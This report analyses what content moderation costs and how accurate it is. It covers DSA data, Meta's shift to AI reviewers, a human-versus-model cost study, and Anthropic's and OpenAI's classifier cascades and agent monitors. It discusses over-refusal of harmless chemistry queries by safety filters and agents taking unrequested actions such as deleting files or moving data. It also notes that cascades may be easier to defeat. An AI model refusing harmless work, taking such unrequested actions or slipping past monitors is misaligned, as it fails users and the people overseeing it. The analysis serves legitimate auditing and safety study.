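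EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and Davies (2026) reports that it ruled against the platform in 70% of 1,400 cases. Users chose to pursue these cases too, so the cases are no more representative than other appeals. Platforms don't have to follow the rulings. In the first half of 2025, such bodies decided 12 YouTube cases on their merits and ruled against YouTube in all of them, but Google reported that it had implemented none of the rulings.

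### Small languages get worse service

An average error rate can hide large differences between languages. To measure the accuracy of its automated moderation on Google Maps, Google had people check a random sample of reviews, photos and other contributions in each language. The tools were right 93% of the time in English, 76% in Irish and 72% in Maltese. The confidence intervals for English (87–96%) and Maltese (64–79%) do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But accuracy was not low in every small language, and in Norwegian it was 94%.

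Staffing also varies by language. In June 2025 YouTube had 246 moderators who had recently reviewed at least ten videos in German, but only six who had done so in Slovak, three in Irish and none in Maltese. Some moderators use translation tools, so people may still check Maltese videos. Language counts are also hard to add up because one moderator may appear under several languages. Meta, for example, reports that all its moderators for the EU are proficient in English but only 4% work exclusively in it.

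Maltese has far less traffic than English, so high volume cannot explain poor results in Maltese. A more likely reason is that a small language provides less material for training the tools and has fewer users over whom to spread the cost of hiring speakers. An AI provider that cites the diversity of its traffic may have a real problem, but the cause is too little traffic in some languages.

### What researchers and auditors have checked

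The DSA lets outsiders check some of the companies' totals. Platforms must send the Commission a "statement of reasons" for each moderation action that restricts a user, and the Commission publishes these statements in its Transparency Database. The eight platforms sent 630 million statements in the second half of 2025.

Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the companies' own reports, which should describe the same activity. For actions that a platform took on its own initiative, Facebook's and Instagram's totals agreed to within about 7%. TikTok reported 259 million actions but sent only 169 million statements to the database. YouTube reported 30 million actions against user content but sent 170,000 statements. X marked almost all its entries as involving no automation but dated the decisions to the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers found implausible.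 YouTube also claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

These mismatches show that the companies keep unreliable records, but they don't show whether the moderation was right. A statement describes a decision without identifying the post. *TikTok, child safety, and the Digital Services Act* (Mutu and Pătraș, 2026) analyses 11.6 million of TikTok's statements to study how the company protects children, but nobody can use the statements to judge the posts.

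Article 37 of the DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. These audits test whether a company meets its legal duties, so a company can pass one and still have a filter with poor recall. For the first audit of YouTube, Google (2024) listed the duties it believed it had met and took responsibility for the internal controls behind that list. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responded to auditors' recommendations on matters such as the company's summary of its terms, its tools for reporting illegal content, and its risk assessment.

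Outside experts have also examined figures that the companies publish voluntarily. Google commissioned a statistical assessment of YouTube's violative view rate from Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had calculated them according to its stated criteria. Such reviews can catch mistakes in sampling or arithmetic, but an auditor would need independent reviewers to relabel a sample of posts to check whether the platform's own reviewers judged them correctly.

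### Meta's mistakes since January 2025

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had been removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Meta relaxed some of its rules and said it would wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations.

By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. For the third quarter, Meta claimed that weekly mistakes worldwide had fallen by more than 90% since January, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*.

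Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the precision of its removals for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of the content Meta has acted on, and that it may use two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. By mid-2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures are lower than those Meta gave for its automated tools in the EU, perhaps because they are global and include decisions by people as well as machines.

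The January admission and the later figures are hard to reconcile with a 90% fall in mistakes. If one or two removals in ten were wrong at the end of 2024, and about one in ten was wrong by autumn 2025, the error rate had at best halved. Mistakes could then fall by 90% only if removals fell by at least 80%. So either Meta was removing far fewer posts, or its figures cover different kinds of removal. Social Media Today also argued that Meta was making fewer mistakes partly because it was enforcing its rules less, which can leave more harmful posts online.

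Meta emphasised that it mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of all the content users produced in the third quarter. That is useful evidence against the claim that safeguards cannot work at high volume, because it means a company can screen hundreds of billions of posts a quarter and leave nearly all the harmless ones alone. But Meta still made more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day in total. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta called a very brief period.

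### Spending, and the replacement of moderators by AI

Companies publish less about what moderation costs, and the available figures are old. Facebook, as Meta was then called, said in 2021 that it expected to spend more than $5 billion on safety and security that year. That amount was about 4% of its $118 billion revenue and covered more than moderation. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told the US Senate in January 2024 that the company expected to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety that year. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is private, so outsiders cannot compare this with audited revenue.

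Meta's $5 billion a year works out to at most about 0.6 cents per item if users produce at least 200 billion pieces of content a quarter, as "hundreds of billions" implies. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines spending from 2021 with traffic from 2025.

Meta is now trying to spend less. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, language models had taken over about half of the company's human review requests by June 2026. Human review of some kinds of content might fall by more than 90%, and the change could save billions of dollars a year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, also reported that AI was doing half of the review work and would do more by the end of the year.

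Meta is replacing many of its human reviewers with the same kind of technology that AI providers sell. A provider that says it cannot afford to review suspicious conversations with a language model should explain why its costs differ from Meta's.

Meta and TikTok both have fewer moderators than before. Meta had about 7,700 for the EU in March 2026 and about 5,900 in August. TikTok's total fell by 41% from 6,354 in October 2024. People were involved in only 5.9% of the 104 million removals that TikTok made in the EU in the first half of 2026. Those removals involving people come to about 13 per moderator per working day, not counting the posts that moderators reviewed and left up.

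Some Meta employees told the Guardian that some teams had lost half their staff and that the AI systems often removed posts wrongly because they missed nuances, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If human reviewers had been wrong in 10 cases out of 100, the AI would have been wrong in about 8.7. Both accounts could be true, since the systems may be better on average but worse in some languages.

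Drecksler notes that user reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while reports of child sexual exploitation rose by about 22%. On Facebook, every major category of report fell by at least 10%. The two services share moderators, so staff cuts alone cannot easily explain the difference. These figures do not show whether Meta's new systems work better or worse than the moderators they replaced. To compare them, Meta would have to test both on the same random sample of posts and publish the results for each language.

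## A 2025 experiment on the price of human and machine review

Meta and TikTok don't publish what they spend to have a person or a model check one post. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of each kind of review on the same 1,500 short videos. All four authors work for Zefr, which sells AI tools that keep advertisements away from unsuitable videos, so the company gains if customers believe AI review is cheap and works well. In The Register's *Humans make better content cops than AI, but cost 40x more* (2025), which Zefr reposted on its website, the company's chief AI officer, Jon Morra, recommended combining people and AI.

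### How the study compared people with models

The videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. They were in about a dozen languages, and roughly a third were in English. The researchers took 500 for each of three subjects that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. A "positive" video was one that some advertisers would avoid, not necessarily one that broke a platform's rules.

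Professional reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video. Six models from Google, OpenAI and Meta received the same footage, or still frames from it, with the title, description and a transcript. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a video counted as positive if any answer was "yes".

A senior colleague then checked a sample of the reviewers' decisions, and the accuracy figures for people come from that check. The comparison probably favours people, because the models were scored against the reviewers' labels. If a reviewer made a mistake that nobody noticed, a model that classified the video correctly would be marked wrong.

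Levi and colleagues summarise accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect reviewer, and it is high only if precision and recall are both high.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 | 3.8 cents |
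| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 | 1.8 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 | 1.9 cents |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 | 1.7 cents |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 | 31 cents |

Human reviewers were the most accurate but cost 35 times as much as Flash-Lite. GPT-4o cost 17 times as much as GPT-4o-mini but scored slightly lower.

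The models did worse on some kinds of video than their averages suggest. GPT-4o found only 64% of the videos about death, injury and military conflict, while Gemini 2.0 Flash found 95%, almost as many as the human reviewers. The models also generally did worse on videos that were not in English. For example, all six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content.

### The price of checking one item

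The cost of human review is the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay. At $20 an hour, for example, 65 cents would buy about two minutes of work. The costs for the Google and OpenAI models are the companies' charges for processing the material and exclude the expense of building and maintaining a system. Counting all expenses would raise both prices, but human review would probably remain much more expensive.

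The experiment used models and prices from early 2025, and AI has become much cheaper since. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built to describe videos for its moderation system. The model costs about $180 per million videos, or 0.018 cents each, compared with $3,444 per million for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 for GPT-4.1. In ByteDance's own test, its model described 54% of the rule-breaking events, about as many as Gemini (55%) and far more than GPT-4.1 (36%). Training such a model makes sense only for a company with many videos to check.

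Text costs even less to classify. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) estimates that several cheap models could classify 50,000 short posts for between $1 and $5, which is at most a hundredth of a cent per post. The best of them agreed with the reference labels 97–99% of the time. But the posts were artificial and in English, and they were fairly clear-cut because Haman kept only those on which three stronger models agreed. The 59 models he tested still recognised only 52% of sarcastic criticism on average.

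Cheap machine review may not be accurate. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, spent about $50 to check more than 5,000 videos from France, Italy and Sweden, most of them twice, at roughly half a cent per check. Their best model agreed only moderately with native speakers about which videos were harmful, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Google's safety filter also blocked the processing of about 1% of the videos, and nudity seems to have triggered it most often. An outsider can afford to check thousands of videos this way, but should first test the model on the rules and languages in question.

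### What happens when violations are rare

In Zefr's test set, 823 of the 1,500 videos, or 55%, were positive. Violations are much rarer in most ordinary traffic, so the precision figures in the table would not carry over. To predict precision elsewhere, an auditor needs the false-positive rate, which Levi and colleagues don't report but which follows from their other figures:

false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

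Here p is the share of positive videos in the test. The result is about 17% for Flash-Lite, 9% for GPT-4o-mini and 2% for people.

If the same reviewers checked 100,000 videos, of which 1,000 (1%) were positive, Flash-Lite would flag 950 of the positive videos and about 17,100 of the others, so only 5% of its flags would be correct. The professional human reviewers, whose F1 in the experiment was 0.98, would flag 970 positive videos and about 2,400 others, so 29% of their flags would be correct.

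F1 depends on precision, so it falls too, from 0.98 to 0.45 for people and from 0.91 to 0.10 for Flash-Lite. GPT-4o-mini's F1 falls to 0.16 and overtakes Flash-Lite's, because its lower false-positive rate matters more when nearly all the videos are harmless. A provider that chose a filter by its F1 on a balanced test could therefore choose one that does worse when harmful videos are rare.

These estimates are sensitive to small errors. Levi and colleagues round precision to two decimal places, and from rounding alone the 29% for people could be anything from about 25% to 35%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text filter in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, allows for such uncertainty by calculating precision at 1%, 5% and 10% prevalence from the lowest plausible recall and the highest plausible false-positive rate. This caution matters most when a filter makes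 no mistakes in a test. If it flags none of 300 harmless items, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1.3%, and at 1% prevalence fewer than half of its flags might be correct.

Human accuracy may also change when violations are rare. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns of alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms start to overlook real cases. More than half of the videos Zefr's reviewers saw were positive, so they had little chance to develop alarm fatigue.

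### Ordinary traffic may be easier

The 17% for Flash-Lite is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because the harmless videos in a balanced test often resemble harmful ones, and most videos on a large platform do not. For example, two models mistook a video in Zefr's test called "grass dealer" for drug content, when it was about a lawn care company.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, provide a way to see how much this matters. They collected four sets of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, decided by hand which posts broke its rules, and gave them to several models. Running Gemini 3.5 on all 4,000 cost at most $49, or about a cent per post. Its false-positive rates, calculated with the formula above, varied enormously:

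| Posts | Share that broke the rules | Gemini's precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From verified organisations | 0% | No flags | 0% |
| Chosen at random | 2.7% | 55% | 1.5% |
| Similar to posts Bluesky had flagged | 34.6% | 80% | 12% |
| Already flagged by Bluesky | 83.7% | 88% | 68% |

Gemini's precision was highest on the posts where its false-positive rate was also highest, because so few of those posts were harmless. On random posts, its false-positive rate was only 1.5%. If 1% of posts were harmful, that rate and its recall of 67% would give a precision of about 31%, compared with the 5% calculated for Flash-Lite. Easier posts may explain only part of the improvement, because the model is also newer and the rules are different.

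The recall figure is less certain. Only 27 of the random posts broke the rules, and Gemini found 18 of them, so its true recall could plausibly be from 48% to 81%. Bluesky's own system raised no false alarms on the random posts but found only 12% of the violations. An auditor who wants a precise estimate of recall on ordinary traffic must label many thousands of posts to find enough violations.

### Using a model first and people second

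People and models can also work in a cascade, in which Flash-Lite, for example, checks all 100,000 videos and people review only those it flags. At Zefr's prices this would cost about $13,600, compared with $65,000 if people reviewed everything. If people make the same share of mistakes on flagged videos as they did in Zefr's test, the cascade would find 92% of the positive videos with a precision of about 69%. It would raise fewer false alarms than human review alone but miss more violations.

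Flash-Lite flags 18% of the videos, and human review of those videos accounts for 86% of the cascade's cost. If Flash-Lite's false-positive rate were 2%, the cascade would cost about $3,700.

The 69% assumes that the two stages err independently, but two automated systems can often make the same mistakes. In the last row of the Bluesky table, Gemini also flagged about two-thirds of the harmless posts that Bluesky had flagged by mistake. Some of those posts may have been borderline, since researchers, not professional moderators, judged them harmless.

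### When to send an item to a person

A cascade doesn't have to send every flagged item to a person. It can send the items on which the model is most likely to be wrong, including some that it didn't flag. The basic rule is to escalate an item when:

chance that the model is wrong × cost of an error > cost of a review

If a human review costs 65 cents and an error costs $1, the review is worth paying for only when the model has more than a 65% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $100, that threshold drops to 0.65%.

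Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom also work for Zefr, tested a way to estimate that chance in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They trained a small second model to predict whether a language model's answer was right. Its inputs were the probabilities behind the answer, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had marked the evidence or the rule as unclear. They tested it on 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and on the same 1,500 videos as the earlier study.

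On the texts, the method chose items for review better than simpler methods did. With GPT-4o-mini, it escalated 148 of about 900 test items, compared with 331 for the best simple measure of confidence, and it better predicted which answers were wrong. Results on the videos were mixed, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite the reported cost was slightly higher than if nobody had reviewed anything.

The reported savings are too large, however. Bachar and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o-mini, errors and reviews on the videos cost $22, compared with $42 for trusting every answer. Their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, by leaving the error's cost out of the total and then also subtracting it. They assume that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, so reviewing the 80 escalated videos cost as much as 51 errors. The test contained only 45 errors, so the reviews could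 not have saved money even if they had caught them all. On the texts, the 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors and, judging by the published costs, caught about 100. That is a saving of 3% or 4%, not the 70% implied by the published figures.

The rule is sound, but the outcome depends on what an error costs. Bachar and colleagues based their figure on the business Zefr would lose if customers left because of mistakes, which works out at roughly 90 cents per error. On the videos, escalation would start to save money if an error cost about $1.40, a little over twice as much as a review. A missed threat of violence is far more serious than a $1.40 loss. A provider that says human review isn't worth the money should therefore state what it assumes an error costs and who bears that cost.

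Missing a violation and flagging something harmless rarely do equal harm, so one threshold for human review may not be enough. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) calculated separate thresholds for a model that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. They assumed a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. Under those assumptions, a person should check a "safe" prediction if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a "warm" prediction if it has more than a 33% chance. These thresholds assume the reviewer is always right. If reviewers make mistakes, escalation improves accuracy only when they are right more often than the model on the items they receive.

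Yu and colleagues also found that a more elaborate estimate of the model's errors did not reliably beat its plain confidence score. When they applied their system to ten other stations, it classified every case as unfamiliar and sent them all for review. A moderation system that did the same with a new language or a new kind of request would need far more reviewers, even if traffic stayed the same.

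Volume affects the escalation rule when reviewers are scarce. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) point out that each escalated item makes later ones wait longer, so escalation becomes less worthwhile as the queue grows. In their model, the best policy depends on the length of the queue, and may mean accepting a doubtful answer that would have been escalated if the queue were shorter. A provider whose traffic doubles will therefore let more errors through if its review staff stays the same, but it can keep the same threshold if it doubles its staff as well.

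## Anthropic's classifiers: screening all of a model's traffic

The studies by Zefr and the Bluesky researchers tested checks on a few thousand items. Anthropic has run an automated check, Constitutional Classifiers, on the live traffic of a commercial model and published how much computing it needs. The check looks for people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, from early 2025, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 adds about 1%.

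### The first version

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) protected a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two classifiers. Both were made by fine-tuning a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which means training it further for one task. One classifier checked the user's prompt, while the other checked Sonnet's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway through. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with buying restricted chemicals.

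To estimate the cost, the researchers took a random sample of 1,000 prompts and answers from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The average prompt was 19,323 tokens long (a token is a short word or part of a word), and the average answer was 607. They applied the prices Anthropic charges its customers.

An outsider can repeat this calculation. Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so an average exchange cost 6.7 cents. The two classifiers together read about 19,930 tokens and wrote almost nothing. At Haiku's price of 80 cents per million tokens read, that cost 1.6 cents, or 23.8% of the price of the exchange. These prices include a profit margin, so the true overhead may be different if Anthropic has a higher margin on one model than on the other.

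Sharma and colleagues also found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase is plausibly between 0.2 and 0.6 points. An earlier prototype had refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

### How the new version works

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The model uses them to produce its answer and then normally discards them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The total is a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Developers find the weights by training the probe on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

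Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a probe as the first stage of a cascade:

1. While Claude reads the prompt and writes its answer, the probe scores every token, using activations from all the model's layers. A running average of the scores prevents one odd word from triggering an alarm.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
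3. The system combines the two scores and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The second classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the question. The formula for the combined score is:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, where zero means harmful and harmless are equally likely and higher numbers mean harm is more likely. The probe has slightly more influence on the final decision than the model that costs thousands of times as much to run.

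*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on similar probes for Google's models, traces cascades of this kind to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. That system's first layer used little computation to reject most of the parts of an image that contained no objects.

Training the probe is harder than running it because each label describes a whole exchange, and much of a harmful exchange may be innocuous. A probe trained in the ordinary way would learn to treat harmless openings as signs of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's averaged score at that point. A token with a score of 5 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of −5, so scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's training error.

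### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so probing a model with L layers of d activations each takes 2 × L × d operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, which comes to about 377,000 operations per token.

Running a separate language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Even a small one, such as Gemma 3 4B with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many as the probe. The 27-billion-parameter model that the probe monitors needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds roughly 0.0007% to that model's computation.

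The probe needs so little extra computation because the large model has already interpreted the text. A company can use a probe only if it has access to the model's activations. A business that rents a model from another company usually sees only the input and output text, so it would have to pay for a separate classifier or rely on the developer's screening.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat Anthropic's safeguards, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier. The two tended to make different mistakes, which helps explain why combining them worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less closely related than those of two language models, so pairing a probe with a language model comes closer to the independent errors assumed in earlier examples than pairing two language models does.

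### From 23.7% to about 1%

Cunningham and colleagues compare the computing costs of four systems, with the previous generation's cost set at 100. The overheads in the table are based on the assumption that the previous generation adds 23.7% to computing cost, the figure Sharma and colleagues measured.

| System | How it works | Relative compute | Implied overhead | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
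| Previous generation | Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads both together | 150 | 35.6% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A smaller model screens everything first | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Final system | A probe screens everything first | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The last overhead is 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at roughly 1% for the traffic of Claude Opus 4, a larger model, so the two estimates need not match exactly. The "previous generation" in the table also differs slightly from the system whose overhead Sharma and colleagues reported, since it used a smaller model to check answers and covered more kinds of weapon.

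The saving between the last two rows follows from the escalation rates. In the two-stage cascade, the first model cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If one check by the second model costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. With a probe that is almost free and an escalation rate of 5.5%, the average falls to 0.055 units, about an eighth of the previous cost, which matches the table.

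Some of the earlier saving came from a newer model and better software, not from cascades. These changes cut the cost of the second-stage classifier to a third of the exchange classifier's.

The second stage accounts for nearly all the remaining overhead, so the total would roughly double if the probe escalated 11% of traffic instead of 5.5%.

### A month of Claude's traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on the traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system records what it would have blocked but doesn't interfere. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. In more than 1,700 hours of separate testing, people who were offered rewards for defeating the system found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight test questions.

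At a billion exchanges a day, the same rates would mean 55 million escalations and 500,000 flags. List prices give an idea of what checking the escalations would cost. If exchanges were as long as those in the 2025 sample, having Haiku 4.5 read 55 million of them would cost about $1.1 million a day, while running all billion exchanges on Sonnet 4.5 would cost about $67 million. The check would therefore add about 1.6% to the cost, and it would add the same percentage at ten billion exchanges a day.

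The percentage depends on which model the system protects. If it protected Haiku 4.5, the same second stage would add about 5%, because the exchanges would cost less while the check cost the same. A provider of small, cheap models could therefore reasonably complain about overhead, though it could also use a smaller classifier.

The system can block an answer without human help. The 500,000 flags would be a bigger problem if people had to read them all. Human review would be a separate expense.

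### What the 0.05% leaves out

A flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of queries refused, but Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Finding out how many flagged queries were harmless would require reviewing them, and neither account reports such a review.

The flag rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be. Nearly all queries are harmless, so a system that flags 0.05% of all queries cannot wrongly flag much more than 0.05% of the harmless ones. Precision could still be very low. Suppose that one query in 100,000 sought help with such a weapon and the system caught every one. At a billion queries a day, 10,000 of the 500,000 flags would be correct, or 2%. Such low precision may be acceptable, since a false alarm denies a user one answer and a missed case could contribute to mass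 killing.

Recall on real traffic is even harder to measure. Random samples work for YouTube because violations account for at least one view in a thousand. At a rate of one in 100,000, a random sample of a million Claude exchanges would contain about ten relevant cases, and reviewers would have to recognise all of them. Anthropic instead relies on people who try to defeat the system. Their attempts provide more information about determined attackers than a random sample would, but cannot be used to measure what share of real misuse gets through.

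A provider can also lower its flag rate by raising the flagging threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An auditor told that a filter flags very little should therefore ask how much harmful traffic it caught at the same threshold.

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares a share of conversations with a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. The final system's refusal rate is about 32% lower than that, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The reduction in computation is much better established than the reduction in refusals.

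### Scientists bear more of the errors

False alarms are more common among people whose work resembles what the filter looks for. Sharma and colleagues tested the first version on three sets of harmless chemistry material:

- On chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test for AI models, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5%.
- On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% that Claude had not already refused.
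- On chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder science test, they wrongly flagged 26%.

The second figure is about nine times the 0.38% for ordinary traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones had trouble understanding difficult chemistry.

Cunningham and colleagues don't report the same tests for the new system, but they mention that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The final system flags 0.05% of queries. If all of those came from the 1% of users who asked most about chemistry and biology, and those users sent 1% of the queries, they would lose one answer in 20. An auditor should therefore ask for the false-positive rate among scientists as well as the average.

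### Can other safeguards be as cheap?

Constitutional Classifiers cover a narrow field in which mistakes could be catastrophic. Most conversations have nothing to do with nerve agents or pathogens, so a probe that uses little compute can rule out nearly 95% of them. Fraud, harassment and self-harm are harder to separate from ordinary conversation, and a probe for those subjects might have to escalate much more traffic.

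Covering more subjects would also cost more. Suppose a provider built ten such systems, one per subject, each with the same escalation and flag rates, and no two ever picked out the same exchange. Together they would escalate 55% of traffic, add about 8% to computing costs and flag 0.5% of queries. This is close to a worst case, because the subjects would overlap and one second-stage model could judge several at once. Even then, the added computing cost would be about a third of what the first version added for chemical weapons alone. Refusals might be a bigger obstacle, because regular users would notice if one query in 200 were refused.

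Testing adds a fixed cost. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a successful attack. OpenAI estimated that part of its automated testing of one model used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000.

The figures for Constitutional Classifiers come from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe its safeguards are strong and cheap. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested the defences of various versions, but only Anthropic has the data behind the cost estimates. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of probes, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues withheld the true costs "for commercial reasons" and gave illustrative ones, such as 0.1% for a probe. They also warned that a cascade may be easier to defeat than its second stage alone, because anything that fools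 the first stage never reaches the second.

The operation counts and list prices nevertheless make a figure of around 1% believable. Anthropic's evidence is also somewhat more credible because it weakens the company's own argument about scale and diversity, made when it introduced Clio. Anthropic has since shown that a provider can check every exchange for this kind of misuse at little cost.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

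OpenAI uses a similar cascade. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, the company scans messages in all conversations for dangerous help with biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to apply OpenAI's rules, classifies the threat the answer might pose and blocks the answer if the risk is too high.

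The first stage of this system identifies a topic, while Anthropic's probe is meant to identify harm. A topic is easier to recognise, but the first stage will also escalate a biology student's homework. The escalation rate therefore depends on how many people ask about biology and could rise if the service became popular with scientists. OpenAI's description gives neither the escalation rate nor the cost.

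OpenAI has also adopted probes, which it calls activation classifiers. It added them to detect cybersecurity misuse when it released GPT-5.6, an earlier model, and now also uses them to help choose which messages to escalate. In some higher-risk uses, they can pause an answer for a second check of whether it is harmful. OpenAI must train them separately for every model, so this part of the cost grows with the number of models it offers, not the number of customers.

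OpenAI has published a few figures on accuracy. For GPT-5.6, it reported an early recall of 93.5% on important prompts from testers who attempted tasks related to new biological threats. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The model and its safeguards together refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures come from test prompts, so they don't measure the rates in ordinary traffic.

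Other kinds of screening are still expensive. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for harmful actions that no user requested, such as deleting files or moving sensitive data without permission. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, which OpenAI says comes at "significant compute cost". OpenAI chose to run this monitor on a product with a very large number of users.

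This monitoring doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's older interfaces for software developers, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In another interface, some requests carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can check each one but cannot link them or automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI attributes these gaps to the way the interfaces work, not to the amount of traffic.

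## Grok's sexualised images: an outsider builds the missing filter

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok has its own account on X, so a user could reply to someone's photo with "@Grok, put her in a bikini" and the account would publish the altered picture. A few weeks later Dave Willner, OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, built a filter for such requests in about an hour.

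### Counting the images

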